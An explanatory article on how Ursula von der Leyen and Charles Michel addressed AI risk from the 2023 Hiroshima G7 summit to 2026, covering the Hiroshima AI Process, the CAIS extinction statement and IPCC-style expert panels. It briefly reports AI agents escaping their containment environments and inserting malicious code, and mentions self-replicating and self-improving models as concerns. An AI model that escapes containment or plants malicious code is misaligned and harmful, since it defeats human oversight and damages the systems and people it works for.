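# Ursula von der Leyen and Charles Michel on AI risk around the 2023 Hiroshima summit

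## What did the EU's two presidents say about AI around the Hiroshima summit?

Ursula von der Leyen and Charles Michel represented the European Union at the G7 summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023. The G7 is a forum of seven large advanced economies (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada), and the EU also takes part. Von der Leyen has led the European Commission, the EU's executive, since December 2019. Michel chaired the European Council, the body of EU heads of state or government, from December 2019 to November 2024. At the summit, the G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme of work on advanced AI that led to a voluntary code of conduct for the companies building it.

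The summit came about six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, when governments were starting to work out what to do about generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. The EU had a head start because the Commission had proposed a law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in April 2021, though the European Parliament and the national governments were still working on its text. Von der Leyen's published remarks at the summit were far milder than the warning about human extinction from AI that she quoted to the European Parliament four months later. Michel's views on AI have to be pieced together largely from speeches on other subjects.

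### Why the EU sends two presidents

The EU has taken part in every working session of the G7 since the Ottawa summit of 1981. According to a background note that accompanies the G7 (2023) communiqué, the EU has all the responsibilities of membership, and the communiqué binds it politically just as it binds the seven countries. However, the presidency rotates only among the countries. Germany held it in 2022, Japan in 2023 and Italy in 2024.

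The EU sends two presidents to G7 summits because its treaties divide the job of representing it abroad. Under the European Union's *Provisions on the Institutions*, the part of the Treaty on European Union that sets up its main bodies, the president of the European Council represents the EU on common foreign and security policy, and the Commission represents it on nearly everything else. A G7 agenda covers both areas, from war to trade or digital markets, so both presidents attend.

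The split has caused friction. On a visit to Ankara in April 2021, Michel took the only chair beside the Turkish president and von der Leyen had to sit on a sofa. The Egmont Institute (2021), a Brussels think tank, examined the EU's external representation in light of the incident. It noted that the Lisbon Treaty names three people to speak for the EU, the two presidents and the High Representative for foreign affairs, and judged that the dispute undermined hopes of a coherent European foreign policy. The arrangement was still in place in June 2026, when von der Leyen gave her *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa* (2026) at the G7 summit in Évian beside António Costa, Michel's successor.

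The powers of the two offices are further apart than their speaking rights. With few exceptions, EU legislation can start only as a proposal from the Commission, which also oversees the application of EU law and runs the budget. So when von der Leyen calls for rules on AI, she heads the institution that drafts them. The European Council sets the EU's "general political directions and priorities", and the treaty bars it from legislating. Its president prepares and chairs the leaders' meetings and tries to bring them to consensus, which is how they take most decisions. Michel therefore had no AI bill to propose. He carried most weight abroad when he repeated what the national leaders had already agreed. (The ministers who pass EU laws together with the European Parliament sit in yet another body, the Council of the EU, which the European Council's president does not chair.)

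### AI at the summit

On 15 May 2023 the two presidents held a joint press conference before leaving for three summits: the Council of Europe in Reykjavík, the G7 in Hiroshima and an EU meeting with South Korea in Seoul. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference*, von der Leyen discussed the themes she expected to dominate, including Ukraine, relations with China, economic security, clean technology and infrastructure finance. She did not mention AI. Her closest reference was a promise to protect "a narrow set of advanced technologies" that would decide the next generation of military advantage, but she did not name them. AI was also absent from the official list of main issues for the Hiroshima summit's eight working sessions, which ranged from Russia's war and nuclear disarmament to food and health.

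The G7's digital ministers met shortly before the summit. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists responsible AI and its global governance among their central topics. The leaders then welcomed the ministers' action plan on AI in their communiqué. Ministers probably handled the AI work, largely before the summit, while von der Leyen spent her press time on the war and China.

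Von der Leyen raised AI on 19 May, in the opening session, which dealt with the global economy, digital matters and trade. *Quotes from President von der Leyen at the first session* (2023), the Commission's published extract, is mostly about clean technology, for which she proposed four fields of cooperation. Its last three sentences are about AI. She called AI's potential benefits great and said that "we need to agree to guardrails to develop AI in the EU", in keeping with democratic values. "Guardrails" is her usual word for rules and safeguards on how people develop and use AI. She also asked for AI systems that are "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory, regardless of their origin".

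She was talking about guardrails in the EU, not calling for world rules, although she was speaking to other governments. The phrase about origin widens the scope somewhat, since a system built in California would have to meet the same standard in Europe as one built in Paris. EU product law generally works this way. Her four adjectives are also ones a product regulator would use. For example, a chatbot that invents medical advice is not accurate, and a recruitment tool that marks down women is discriminatory. "Safe" could cover much larger dangers, but nothing else she said in that session suggests she meant them.

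The leaders' communiqué (G7, 2023) followed on 20 May. AI is the last item in its long opening list of aims, just below migration, and takes up most of one later paragraph, which also covers quantum technology and the metaverse. The leaders observed that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". They wanted standards bodies to develop international technical standards for AI together with companies and other interested parties. They also wanted "interoperability" between national frameworks, meaning roughly that a company that complies with one country's rules should not have to start from nothing in the next.

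The G7 leaders accepted that approaches and policy instruments for regulating AI "may vary across G7 members". The EU needed that flexibility because it was writing a binding law, while Japan and the United States relied on voluntary measures. The leaders also said that work on AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". This wording seems intended to protect the EU's AI Act, although they did not name it.

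The leaders gave their most concrete instructions on generative AI, which they saw a need to take stock of immediately. They encouraged the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does policy research, to consider analysing the effects of policy. They also encouraged the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, to run practical projects. They told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process and hold discussions by the end of the year. The suggested topics were governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible use.

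The communiqué's passage on AI did not mention human extinction or loss of control over AI. Timing explains only part of this. The Center for AI Safety did not publish its one-sentence warning about extinction, the CAIS statement, until 30 May, after the summit, but a widely reported open letter had called in March for a six-month pause in training the largest models, partly because people might lose control of them. The leaders chose problems their ministries already faced, such as copyright claims and faked news. Reuters' *G7 calls for developing global technical standards for AI* (2023) led with the standards, a fair choice given how little else in the passage was definite. CSIS listed emerging technology alongside national security and energy among the areas the summit highlighted, which gives AI more prominence than its space in the communiqué suggests.

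### The Hiroshima AI Process

The Commission later dated the process to 19 May, the first day of the summit, though the instruction to ministers is in the communiqué of 20 May. A G7 working group took on the work, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The digital ministers issued a statement on their progress on 7 September 2023, and the leaders issued their own statement on 30 October.

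In May the leaders had asked for discussions on generative AI. In October the G7 (2023) leaders broadened this to "advanced" AI systems in general, with foundation models and generative AI as the chief examples. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many different tasks. The leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. There are 11 principles, according to Alzheimer Europe's *G7 Leaders' Statement welcomes outcome of Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). The leaders also welcomed a code of conduct for developers, which explains what following the principles would involve.

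The process came closest to addressing the most severe risks in the code. The G7 asked developers to examine dangers including help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last of these is a loss-of-control concern, and the May communiqué contained nothing comparable. However, it is only one item in a list, and the code is voluntary.

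Von der Leyen was among the leaders who endorsed the October statement, and she put more effort into it than into her three sentences in May. ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023) quotes her calling on AI developers to sign and implement the code "as soon as possible". She described the EU as "already a regulatory frontrunner with the AI Act" and as a contributor to guardrails "at global level", whereas in May she had spoken of guardrails for AI in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the principles and the code would complement, internationally, the binding rules EU legislators were then finalising.

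The code therefore had a modest role. The law would bind companies inside the EU, while the code offered governments elsewhere that did not want such a law a common text that companies could choose to apply. The European Commission said in October 2023 that the first signatories would be announced soon, and that the G7 would review and update both documents as the technology changed. The OECD took on the follow-up, and in February 2025 it opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare what companies claim to do. Companies that decline to report face no penalty under the scheme.

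### Michel's record

Michel was talking about AI well before the summit, nearly always as part of a larger argument about Europe's digital independence. In 2020 he gave a speech, *The Digital in a fractious world*, to a forum of the *Financial Times* and ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators. He predicted that "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI would give European businesses a competitive edge, and placed Europe between an American model that put business above all and a Chinese model of state control. He also gave one specific example of misuse that he called unacceptable, in which insurance companies apply AI to people's individual data to select clients and optimise profits.

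The following February, Michel (2021) went further in *Digital sovereignty is central to European strategic autonomy*. He said Europe had "enormous potential" in data and AI, then compared the abuse of personal data with the over-exploitation of natural resources. Companies abused data for profit, he said, and states such as China did so to control their citizens. He said people would not accept being turned into objects, with their choices "guided by secret algorithms". Later that year, in *EU's Digital Revolution*, given at a digital summit in Tallinn, he asked for transparency in how algorithms are deployed. He listed the AI Act among the bills before the legislators. He had no legislative power himself, but he promised that the European Council would give the bills fresh impetus at its October meeting.

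Michel said less about AI in the spring of 2023 than he had before, although it had become front-page news. His article in the Global Governance Project's *G7 Japan* (2023), a briefing book for the summit, did not mention AI. It dealt mainly with deglobalisation, poverty, food security, climate finance and health. A short passage covered digital technology, which he wanted "anchored in trust", with safe data and robust safeguards for fundamental freedoms.

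A search found no remarks by Michel on AI from the 15 May press conference or from Hiroshima itself. Reporters at the summit quoted him announcing sanctions on Russian diamonds (Belga News Agency, *EU confirms restrictions on trade in Russian diamonds*) and discussing relations with China (Reuters, *EU's Michel calls for 'stable and constructive' cooperation with China*, 2023). In Seoul the day after the summit ended, he mentioned AI once, alongside semiconductors and quantum computing, as a field for cooperation with South Korea (Michel, *Press statement by President Charles Michel following the EU-Republic of Korea summit*, 2023). When he told his hosts what the G7 had discussed, he singled out supply chains, though he was introducing a point about economic security at the time.

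Michel may well have said more in the G7 working sessions, which are closed, and leaders publish only part of what they say in them. The communiqué went out in the name of the leaders, including Michel, and the European Council's website carries its opening, which includes a line on AI governance. He therefore shared in the summit's collective position on AI, though no separate position of his own has turned up.

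The same caution applies to Michel's address to the UN General Assembly on 20 September 2023, a week after von der Leyen quoted the extinction warning in Strasbourg. UNRIC's *EU at the UN General Assembly* (2023), a summary from the UN's information office in Brussels, covers his proposals on the Security Council veto, the war in Ukraine, climate change, pandemics and reform of the global financial system. It does not mention AI, but a summary of that length could easily omit a sentence or two. A search also found no sign that Michel attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

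His strongest words on AI came a year later, near the end of his term. He told the General Assembly on 26 September 2024 that data and AI were "instruments of power", and even of "economic and political subjugation and dominance", and that they had now become weapons of war. UNRIC's *"A Third World War is possible", says Charles Michel* reports that he also said the world needed to manage this progress "on a global scale" and backed the UN Secretary-General's efforts to do so. In the same speech he said there was no freedom in a world that reduces each person to their personal data, which is close to what he had said about citizens and secret algorithms in 2021. Over those years his worry remained largely that people and states would use AI to dominate others, though by 2024 it also included armed conflict. That is a serious risk, but a different one from AI escaping human control.

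### Did the office limit him?

The treaty's division of labour explains much of the difference between the two presidents. Rules for AI products fall under the EU's internal market, so the Commission proposes them and speaks for them abroad. It was natural for von der Leyen to speak about AI in a G7 session on the economy and digital matters, and for Michel to announce sanctions and talk about China. Michel also depended on consensus among 27 national leaders, which gave him reason to avoid bold claims about a technology on which they had not agreed a common position.

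This does not explain everything, because Michel did not always wait for an agreed position. In 2020 he proposed an international treaty on pandemics, which governments went on to negotiate. In his 2023 speech at the UN he proposed a summit on reforming international institutions. His office left him room for global initiatives of his own, and he used it for health and the UN system. He held the same office, under the same EU treaty, when he made his 2024 remarks on AI.

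Costa's conduct supports the same conclusion. In September 2025, as president of the European Council, he gave a speech on AI to the UN Security Council, with no more legal power than Michel had held. But the Security Council deals with peace and security, where the treaty lets the European Council's president speak for the EU, and by late 2025 AI had a place on diplomatic agendas that it lacked in May 2023. The speech is therefore weak evidence that Michel could have led on AI in a G7 session about the economy. It is much better evidence that he could have spoken about AI at the UN, where he had a platform every September but, as far as published accounts show, warned about AI only in 2024.

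## What did von der Leyen say about extinction risk, and has she kept to it?

Von der Leyen read out a warning about human extinction from AI in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, four months after Hiroshima. There is no sign that she has taken the warning back, but her emphasis has changed twice since then. In 2025 she talked mostly about investment. In September 2026 she backed a slowdown of the most advanced systems, citing the dangers of hacking and self-improving models. Press accounts of that speech do not quote her using the word "extinction".

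### The sentence she quoted

The warning was the CAIS statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the most capable models.

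The sentence does not explain how AI could kill everyone, give a probability or date, or recommend a policy. One signatory might fear a virus that terrorists design with AI's help, and another a system that escapes human control. They might put the chance at one in two or one in two hundred. This vagueness let people with very different views sign, and it also lets a politician quote the sentence without committing to anything specific. Its one definite claim is the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have treaties, inspectors and stockpiles for those, so a government that really agreed with the sentence would have a lot to do.

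### What the speech did with it

AI first comes up in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* as something on young voters' minds, along with the war in Ukraine, climate change and the chances of finding a house or a job. She later mentions it as a source of new problems in the labour market and as one of the technologies she wants to fund through a proposed EU investment scheme. The main passage on AI follows the section on the economy.

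The passage begins with the internet. Von der Leyen said Europe had responded to disinformation, harmful content and threats to privacy with new laws on digital services and markets, and should lead on AI in the same way. She gave the benefits of AI one line, citing better healthcare, higher productivity and help with climate change. Then she turned to "the very real threats" and quoted the CAIS statement in full, crediting it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She named no other threat from AI in the passage, so a listener who knew nothing else about the subject would have thought extinction was the main worry.

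Right after the quotation, von der Leyen described AI as accessible, powerful and adaptable to civilian and military uses, and said it was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. She concluded that there was "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". These points support acting quickly but don't explain how extinction might come about. She endorsed the warning with her own judgement, "very real", but relied on its signatories for its substance.

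She then proposed a global framework for AI with three pillars, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

She listed the AI Act under guardrails. She said that the "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way", called the Act a blueprint for the whole world, and asked Parliament and the national governments to adopt it as soon as possible. The Commission had proposed the law two years before the CAIS statement, so the proposal can't have been a response to it.

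On governance, she proposed a world panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments. This proposal came closest to filling the gaps in the CAIS statement, because such a panel could try to estimate how likely the worst outcomes are and explain how they might happen.

The third pillar was about building more AI. She said Europe had three of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, and announced that the EU would open its machines to AI start-ups to train their models. She also wanted companies to commit voluntarily to the principles of the AI Act before it came into force, and pointed to seven large firms that had accepted voluntary rules in the United States. She said all this work should lead to "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI".

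There is little conflict between von der Leyen quoting a warning about extinction and, a few minutes later, offering computing power for training more AI. The CAIS statement does not call for a halt to AI development, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed it. A start-up with a share of a public supercomputer was also unlikely to overtake those companies. It matters more that she did not ask for tests of dangerous capabilities before a model's release, or for an authority able to halt a training run. Someone whose main worry was extinction would probably have asked for one of these, whereas the measures she did propose would have made just as much sense without the CAIS sentence.

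### New Delhi and New York

Her speech to the G20 supports that reading. In New Delhi on 10 September 2023, three days before the address in Strasbourg, she had already called for a new global framework on AI and a body similar to the IPCC. *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023) does not mention extinction. She spoke of "systemic societal risks", which could cover anything from mass disinformation to a failure of the banking system, and gave roughly the second half of her time to digital public infrastructure such as Covid certificates. She added the extinction warning later, when she presented the proposals to Parliament.

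She did make one argument in both places, that the people building AI were themselves warning about it. In New Delhi she found it "telling" that even the makers and inventors of AI were asking politicians to regulate it. In Strasbourg she put developers first when she described who had signed the warning. She made the same argument again three years later.

Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, quoted the same sentence to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2023. He said the main risks of the most advanced AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He mentioned biological threats, cyber attacks and losing control of the machines, and responded to those who might think this was science fiction. He also described a government taskforce that was learning to test such models, and said nobody could "hold back the tide" of AI development. He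 called the warning an "expert consensus", which was too strong because well-known researchers rejected it. Dowden explained the danger much more clearly than von der Leyen had, but unlike her he had no binding law close to adoption.

Her warning was not a common European position either. At the same UN debate, the speaker for Malta, an EU member state, complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" and said the right decisions would make AI a force for good.

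### The argument about the warning

Most critics in 2023 criticized the idea of extinction risk and the people promoting it, and paid little attention to von der Leyen. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued that October that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to bring about regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of similar lobbying. LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from rules against doing so.

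Others objected that the warning drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had made this case in March 2023 against the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They wanted regulators to look at exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their objection fits von der Leyen's AI passage fairly well, since extinction was the only AI threat in it, but it fits her policy less well because the Commission had drafted the AI Act largely with present harms such as discrimination in mind.

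Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which did not look like the behaviour of someone serving a big company's interests. Bengio was a university professor in Montreal. Their signatures are good evidence that the worry did not start as a marketing plan, though company chiefs could still find it useful. Von der Leyen would have needed to know whether the risk was real, and neither side's motives can settle that.

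### From Bletchley to the budget conference

Von der Leyen continued to raise the subject for a while. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, she called for a well-funded, independent scientific community to evaluate AI risks and for safety standards accepted worldwide. She also wanted developers to report serious incidents and an international alert system to be set up. These proposals were closer to what the CAIS statement seemed to require than anything in her September speech. Incident reports and alerts help against a danger that nobody can yet describe well, because they do not depend on guessing its form in advance.

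By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen was focusing on investment. She rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the AI race and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. In her State of the Union address that September, she said that "European AI is crucial for our independence", according to heise online's *Resilience 2.0*. She could hold these views and still believe that AI might end in catastrophe, but that risk was no longer part of her argument.

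In May 2025, she reportedly told a conference on the EU budget that AI would approach human reasoning as early as the following year, rather than around 2050 as earlier forecasts had suggested. She was arguing that budgets need to be flexible. A group of scientists later asked her to withdraw the remark, reportedly because it relied on predictions by AI company chiefs and not on research. The forecast looks more plausible now because AI has advanced a great deal since, but its sourcing still looks weak. The episode shows how much weight she gives to what the industry says about its own products.

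### "Pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen returned to the dangers of AI in her State of the Union address of 16 September 2026, and was much blunter about AI than in 2025. In the opening pages, she called kick-starting the economy "our number one priority" and said that the speed of technological change was affecting jobs, society and democracy (von der Leyen, *State of the Union 2026 Address*). Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, report her warning that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that models able to improve themselves were a growing danger. She also referred to recent incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the environments meant to contain them and inserted malicious code.

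She then told Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced companies were saying "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". She promised to invite the main labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

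Pacing the frontier means slowing the rate at which the leading labs make their best models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the phrase in an essay four days earlier, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei asked rival labs to slow down and to let outside evaluators work inside them. He also wanted an antitrust exemption from Washington so that competitors could coordinate legally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, arguing that labs already had enough reason to build safely.

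Von der Leyen's language was less apocalyptic in 2026 than in 2023, and her account of the danger was better. She named two ways AI could do enormous damage and had real incidents to point to, whereas in 2023 she had named the worst possible outcome without saying how AI could cause it.

She was still "an optimist that AI has the potential to benefit humanity", so long as "we get it right", according to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026). In *Ursula von der Leyen spune că poziția Europei față de AI este*, an article for the Romanian news site HotNews, Ciobanu (2026) reports that she spoke of "enormous risks" and also of making the most of AI to raise productivity and the quality of life.

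The larger change concerned Europe's place in the AI race. She said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to be among "the ones who draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025. It also makes a slowdown easier for her to support. If European companies are going to make their money by using AI in factories and hospitals, they lose little when American labs take longer over the next model. Her safety argument and Europe's commercial interest are now aligned, as they were not when she was promising to compete in the race, though this does not make her concern insincere.

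Reactions were mixed even among people who want strict rules. Soares and Jahangir quote Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, who found her "unusually direct" about advanced AI. But he also wanted clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an explanation of what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was working with industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

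Crider's complaint is a new form of the 2023 charge of serving the big AI companies. It is stronger this time because the CAIS statement had many academic signatories, while in 2026 von der Leyen based her case for slowing down on the opinions of the chief executives. The incidents she cited are some independent evidence, and they would have been a sounder basis than the opinions of people she would have to regulate.

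### What has come of the promise

Von der Leyen did not say when she would meet the labs or which companies she would invite, as Stanciuc points out. The European Commission's list of initiatives from the speech gives no date for the meeting either, although it schedules new programmes for industrial AI, in fields from health to defence, for November. By early December 2026, no report had turned up that the meeting had taken place. EU leaders discussed AI at a summit in Dublin in mid-November, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026), but that discussion was among governments.

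Her other promise was closer safety cooperation with like-minded countries, and Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) names Canada and the United Kingdom as the first. The cooperation is meant to cover model evaluation, verification and early warning. The early warning work resembles the alert system she proposed at Bletchley three years earlier, so she has been consistent on this point, though slow to act on it.

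It is doubtful that the EU can slow AI development. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that Members of the European Parliament gave the idea a mixed response, and that sceptics among them noted that most leading developers are outside Europe. US officials and some technology executives also argue that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that the invitation showed Europe positioning itself to govern frontier AI. But she warned that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate models, builds on itself, so Europe may find models harder to evaluate if it gives up on building them.

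The EU has some leverage. The Commission can enforce the AI Act against the same companies' models, and those companies want to sell in Europe. The Commission also enforces EU competition law, so it could tell rival labs whether an agreement to slow down would be legal in Europe, as Amodei wanted Washington to do in the United States. Press accounts of the speech do not mention such an offer. She offered support for "ongoing industry efforts", which lets the labs decide how much to slow down and leaves her nothing to support if they stop or never start.

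## What became of von der Leyen's proposal for an IPCC-like panel on AI?

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which resembles the panel von der Leyen proposed in her September 2023 speech. It published a preliminary report in July 2026. A separate group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Neither body gives technology companies the seats she wanted for them, and no evidence has been found that her speech led to either.

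### What she proposed

The proposal takes up only a few sentences of the 2023 State of the Union address. Von der Leyen praised the IPCC for giving policymakers the latest science and said AI needed a similar body to study its risks and its benefits for humanity. The body would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts. She said this would allow a "fast and globally coordinated response", building on the Hiroshima Process and other work. *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* (2023), an AFP story published in The Peninsula, mentioned the companies in its first sentence.

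She did not say how many members the panel would have, who would choose them, who would pay or which organisation would host it. She also left open whether it would summarise published research or run its own tests on AI models, whether it would recommend policies, and whether governments would have to approve its findings, as they do at the IPCC. A short speech can't settle all of this, but the usefulness of such a panel depends largely on these choices.

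### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. An assessment begins when the governments agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments picks the authors. The authors, who are volunteers, review the published research, write chapters and revise them after comments from outside experts and then from governments. At the end, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects to any sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters.

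A full IPCC assessment cycle takes five to eight years, and the sixth ran from 2015 to 2023. Even the special report on 1.5 °C of warming, which governments asked for in December 2015, did not come out until October 2018.

### Does the model suit AI?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC in the *Financial Times* in October 2023, arguing that politicians don't understand AI well enough to make good decisions about it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supported this argument when it found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without independent assessments, these governments have to rely on what developers or larger countries tell them.

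The obvious objection to an IPCC-like panel on AI is that it would be too slow. A report that takes seven years would describe AI systems that nobody uses any more, and it could hardly support the fast response von der Leyen wanted. Even a yearly report may be too slow, as the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) pointed out when it asked the UN panel's co-chairs what they planned to publish between reports. The UN panel has started to write short papers on particular events, which is a reasonable answer, but these help less with questions that need years of data, such as how AI affects wages.

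The IPCC also depends on a kind of evidence that AI researchers often lack. Climate scientists can use public records from satellites and weather stations, whereas the companies that build advanced AI hold much of the best evidence about it. According to the UN panel's report, those companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share.

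Von der Leyen may have meant seats for companies to address this problem, though she did not say so. The IPCC has no such seats, but trade associations can observe its meetings and nominate experts. Company engineers know things that outsiders don't. But a seat would not oblige a company to disclose anything, and it would give the company a say in conclusions about its own products. A legal duty to hand over test results would address the problem more directly.

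Government approval is harder to judge. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later, but reaching that agreement takes time and softens the wording. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He thinks the climate and biodiversity bodies show that a balance is possible. AI may be a harder case because its researchers disagree about basic matters, including whether the extinction warning made sense. A panel can report such disagreements openly, which is still more useful to a minister than hearing from one side.

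### Earlier attempts

The idea was almost five years old when von der Leyen took it up. France and Canada announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, also modelled on the IPCC, in December 2018. The United States was wary of it. By the time it started in June 2020, it had become the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States and the EU among its 15 founding members. The partnership ran working groups and practical projects but never regularly assessed the science. Von der Leyen did not mention the partnership when she proposed her panel.

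Others made similar proposals in 2023. Rishi Sunak's had the clearest result. In late October Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said he would ask the countries at Bletchley to set up a global expert panel, and he also cited the IPCC. The panel would write a report on the state of AI science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction warning that von der Leyen quoted, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the encyclopedia article of the same name, 96 experts published the first edition in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and an update followed in October. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of India's AI summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

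For the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 independent experts wrote the report and had full discretion over its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments can therefore advise on the content but not veto it. The report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, a narrower scope than the risks and benefits von der Leyen had in mind. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's page *International AI safety report 2026*.

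The EU has played a supportive but fairly small part in the report. It supplied a nominee, and at Bletchley von der Leyen had backed independent evaluation of AI risks. The report has shown that experts can produce a yearly assessment without line-by-line approval. Its weakness is that most of the world's governments had no part in it, because it grew out of a summit with a limited guest list.

### The UN panel

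In September 2024, an expert group advising the UN Secretary-General published recommendations, the first of which was to create a scientific body on AI modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). UN members agreed to create one that month in the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital cooperation.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General draws up the list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and write one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. Their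 reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and cannot cover military AI. This exclusion leaves a gap, since von der Leyen had mentioned military as well as civilian uses of AI shortly before proposing her panel.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on appointing the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two Americans still sit on it. The objection matters because the panel cannot demand evidence, and many of the companies that hold that evidence are American.

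The EU has backed the panel throughout. In its *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), it asked for members from law, ethics and economics as well as computing. By June 2026 it was more concerned with independence. In its questions to the co-chairs that month, it noted that many members had ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes, and it wanted safeguards to keep those organisations from joining or having access to the panel's internal deliberations. In 2023 von der Leyen had wanted companies involved. The EU's later position is better, since the panel has to judge whether those companies' products are safe.

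The panel's funding raises a similar problem. The resolution provides UN staff only within existing budgets and encourages voluntary donations. The panel's report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed. Such links don't show that anyone changed a finding, but regular public funding would remove the suspicion.

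### What the panel has published

The two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. Bengio said the panel's 40 members had split into seven working groups, with drafts and meetings open to every member. They had only a few months, so the first report would be preliminary, with a full one in 2027. Ressa said that agreement across national lines had been surprisingly easy, but that consensus among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre. She told governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

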